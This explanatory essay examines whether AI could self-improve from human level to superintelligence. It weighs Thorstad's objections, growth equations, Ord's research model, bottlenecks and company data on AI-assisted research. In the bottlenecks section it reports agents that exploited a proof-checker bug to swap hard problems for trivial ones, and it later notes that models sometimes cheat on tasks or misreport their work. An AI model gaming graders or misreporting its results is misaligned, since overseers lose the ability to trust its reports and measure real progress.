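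The second objection is that bottlenecks may limit how much AI development can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Some parts of AI development, such as building chip factories and power stations, will be hard to speed up. Physical limits may stop other parts from improving at all.

Thorstad also points out that performance has grown much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

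His most direct objection to Chalmers is that the evidence for proportional returns is local. Chalmers had observed that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing important. This example comes from one moment at the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It also concerns design skill more than intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers.

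A period of accelerating growth can mislead people about what comes next. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to historical data on world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at about 11 billion.

### The best replies

The fishing analogy leaves out the number of people fishing. One commenter on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper noted that leading models of economic growth assume that ideas get harder to find and still predict accelerating growth, provided that AI can do most kinds of work and the proceeds pay for more AI. Someone defending the paper replied that diminishing returns were meant as one of several reasons to ask for strong evidence, not as a decisive objection.

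Genewein and colleagues compare how long it takes to add human and artificial researchers. Keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many people as it did in the 1970s, and each of them needed years of training. A company with capable artificial researchers could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. This is a good reply as far as thinking is concerned, but it does not help with experiments, which may need more computers or more time however many researchers there are.

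Developers can get around some bottlenecks by substituting one input for another. If data is scarce, they can design algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. Even if bottlenecks limited progress to ten times its present speed, a decade of progress would still fit into a year.

The objection about linear performance depends heavily on the units. If a chess program gains the same number of rating points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially because they are multiplied by the same factor each year. Chalmers noted that for any measure of intelligence that explodes, there is almost certainly another, perhaps its logarithm, that does not.

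Nobody has fully answered the objection that the evidence is local. Chalmers says that proportional returns need to hold for only a limited number of generations, perhaps 100. That makes the claim easier to believe, but it still concerns returns at levels of ability that nobody has observed. Thorstad is right that a few early successes cannot show that such returns would last.

However, he argues against a stronger claim than the extension claim, namely that rapid, accelerating growth will take AI orders of magnitude beyond people. The extension claim does not specify a speed. If ideas get harder to find, AI might take a century to go from human level to superintelligence and still get there by the same path.

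### A simple growth equation

Many models of self-improving AI use some version of this equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and k sets the speed at the start. The exponent p describes how strongly current capability affects the speed of improvement. When A doubles, improvement becomes about 1.4 times as fast if p is 0.5, twice as fast if p is 1, and about 2.8 times as fast if p is 1.5.

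Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.5 years | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 3.9 years | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 years | 4 | 7.4 | No finite value |

The middle column shows ordinary exponential growth. In the last column, A equals 1/(1 − t/4)², where t is the time in years, so it grows without limit as t approaches 4. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

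After one year the three columns are almost the same, so early measurements would hardly distinguish them. In all three, A eventually reaches any given level. It reaches 100 after 3.6 years if p is 1.5, after about 9 years if p is 1, and after 36 years if p is 0.5. A low value of p therefore rules out an explosion but not superintelligence. Progress would stop only if the equation no longer held, for example because A had a ceiling or because each gain was half the previous one.

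### Where p comes from

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how p follows from a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is higher the faster ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, L is the available computing power multiplied by A, the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into research. Substituting this for L and holding computing power fixed gives p = 1 + λ − β.

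The equation therefore already includes, as β, the growing difficulty that Thorstad's pond illustrates. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, meaning the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty. Ord points out that A in this model measures efficiency, not intelligence. The model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but AI researchers could also work on making the systems more intelligent.

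Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call r. Growth starts to accelerate when r passes 1, as it does when p passes 1, but the two numbers are different. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

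These estimates come from limited data about a period when people did nearly all the research, so Thorstad's point about local evidence applies to them too. But they are better evidence than earlier models had. The 2022 version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* explains that Bostrom derived hyperbolic growth by assuming that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He inferred this from Moore's law by assuming that the effort behind it had been roughly constant, when it had grown enormously.

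Another difficulty is that researchers need computers for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that better software alone might set off an intelligence explosion if labour can easily replace computing power. Otherwise, a million extra artificial researchers would mostly be waiting for computing power. Software alone could then cause an explosion only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that human researchers could have caused the explosion without AI.

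Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on this as mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already learn a good deal from very small experiments, but nobody knows whether small experiments will remain enough.

### Why no real system follows the last curve

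In the column for p = 1.5, improvements must arrive faster and faster without limit. Chalmers quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, in which machines double their own speed after two years, then after another year, then six months, then three months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years, and the 40th would have to take about a ten-thousandth of a second.

Ord calls the time one trip round the loop takes the generation time. Chan and colleagues report that a large training run can now take three months or more. On the curve for p = 1.5, A has to double in less than three months once it passes about 22. Developers could keep up for a while by making each generation a bigger improvement, or by repeatedly improving one model without retraining it from the start. But if each generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into four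 years, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot make A infinite.

This does not rule out an explosion. Ord describes growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. In one case, A is squared at regular intervals, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. A hyperbolic curve could also describe AI well over a large range of ability and then fail when progress reached a physical limit. We cannot tell from the equation whether that limit is just above human level or far beyond it.

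### Four pathways

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get from AGI to superintelligence, which could all happen at the same time. The four ways differ in how far they continue the process developers use now.

| Pathway | What happens | Relation to the current process |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, larger models and more data | Continues it |
| New paradigms | Researchers find a different kind of architecture or training | Breaks with it |
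| Collectives | Many human-level systems divide up the work | Keeps the models but relies on how they work together |
| Recursive improvement | AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI | Continues it at first, but might lead to a new paradigm |

Scaling is the clearest case of continuity, but Genewein and colleagues doubt that computing power alone would take a single model to superintelligence. A chess engine that examined every possible sequence of moves would run out of time long before it played well. Strong engines search selectively, and the big gains came from better ways to choose what to search. Similarly, giving today's models more time to compute an answer helps only up to a point.

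A new paradigm would break the path, but it is hard to say what counts as one. Genewein and colleagues distinguish paradigm shifts, such as a completely new architecture, from evolutions of current methods, such as models that keep learning after release. On this view, reasoning models, which kept the transformer, were an evolution. But if every successful change counts as an evolution, the extension claim can never be wrong. A fairer test, based on Chalmers's idea of an extendible method, is whether developers reached the new system by improving what they had or by starting again with something else.

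A group of AI systems could reach superintelligence even if no single system exceeds human ability. A company could run millions of human-level systems, each faster than a person, and an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly instead of through layers of managers. The 10,000 copies behind the Navier–Stokes proof are an early example, although OpenAI used a model that was already exceptional at mathematics. Human groups also benefit from members with different knowledge and training. Genewein and colleagues say that today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel, and that nobody yet knows how much a group of near-identical copies can gain in other ways.

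Recursive improvement can work through code, data or cooperation. AI can write better training programs or design better chips. It can produce proofs, tools and worked solutions that later models learn from. Or a group of systems can specialise and use the resources this frees for further growth. AlphaZero improved through data, learning from games against itself while its basic design stayed the same.

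### Bottlenecks, and which ones depend on human level

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks. Four have no particular connection to human ability: the supply of money, chips and energy, the growing difficulty of research, the possibility that neural networks are the wrong approach, and deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. Any of these could stop AI well below human level or far above it. Governments might choose to act when AI reaches about human level, but that would be a political decision rather than a natural limit on intelligence.

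The other three matter more for the extension claim because they come from AI's dependence on people. The first is the supply of human text, which is growing too slowly to train ever larger models. Developers can replace some of this text with simulations and with solutions that models produce and check. This works better in programming than in biology, where an experiment may take months.

A second possibility is that models trained on human writing can only recombine human concepts, a limit Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since people needed more than two centuries and many experiments to get from Newton to Einstein. A fairer test would be whether AI systems that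 could run experiments and publish their results would eventually invent the missing concepts. If they could not, single models might stay near human level, although large groups of them could still go further.

The third is evaluation. People can grade work at or below their own level, but they may not recognise a better answer when they see one. Automatic graders can be exploited. In one study that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group, though some agents objected. A self-improving system with a grader like that could keep raising its scores without becoming more capable.

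### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Chan and colleagues have collected company figures that show a rapid change. At Anthropic, the AI-written share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI and Google report using AI in nearly all their technical work.

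None of these figures measures the pace of progress directly. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, is closer to a measure of the pace of progress.

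AI has also begun to do the parts of research that require judgement. Chan and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems predicted better than experts which research ideas would succeed, and one in which AI found better solutions than people did to an AI safety problem. But GPT-6 still fails some of the debugging problems that experienced OpenAI researchers can solve in hours or days. Models also sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done.

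Chan and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution has not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but is probably approaching it. The group includes staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some of them therefore know the work at first hand, but these companies also benefit when people expect rapid progress.

Even without an intelligence explosion, these figures support part of the extension claim. Companies are already using their AI systems to help develop new ones, although the current systems don't match people at everything. The evidence does not yet show that this development would continue without human researchers. People still choose the main directions at these companies, and the hardest 10 per cent of their work may matter more than the rest.

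### An arbitrary point or a place where progress slows

If human level is an arbitrary point, an ability should improve at about the same rate before and after it passes the best people. Chess programs' ratings kept rising on trend after the programs overtook the world champion. But a chess program can learn from the results of games, so abilities that models learn mainly from human examples and opinions, such as teaching or legal argument, would be a more informative test.

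Tests of whether the same path leads past human level must be able to measure performance above that level, and their graders must be able to recognize it. A study of AI teachers should therefore measure how much their pupils learn rather than how highly other teachers rate the lessons.

If progress slows, comparing different abilities should help to show why. If progress in legal argument, teaching and management slows as models match the best people in each field, at different dates and with different amounts of computing power, the likely cause is dependence on human data or human judgement. Human level would then be a real obstacle. If progress in all three slows in the same year, with some abilities above human level and others well below it, the cause is more likely to be a shortage of chips, money or ideas.

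Developers could also test directly whether imitation limits a model by training one only on the work of mediocre lawyers or programmers. If the model never did much better than they did, imitation would be holding it back. If further training on results took it well past them, the method could be extended in that field.

For recursive improvement, the most useful number would be r for research that AI does largely by itself. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide spending between human staff, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers, which would allow better estimates. If r stays above 1 as people withdraw from the work, progress should accelerate until some other limit stops it. If r settles at a steady value below 1, each percentage gain will take longer than the last, but AI will still pass human level and keep improving. Progress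 would halt only if r kept falling towards zero.
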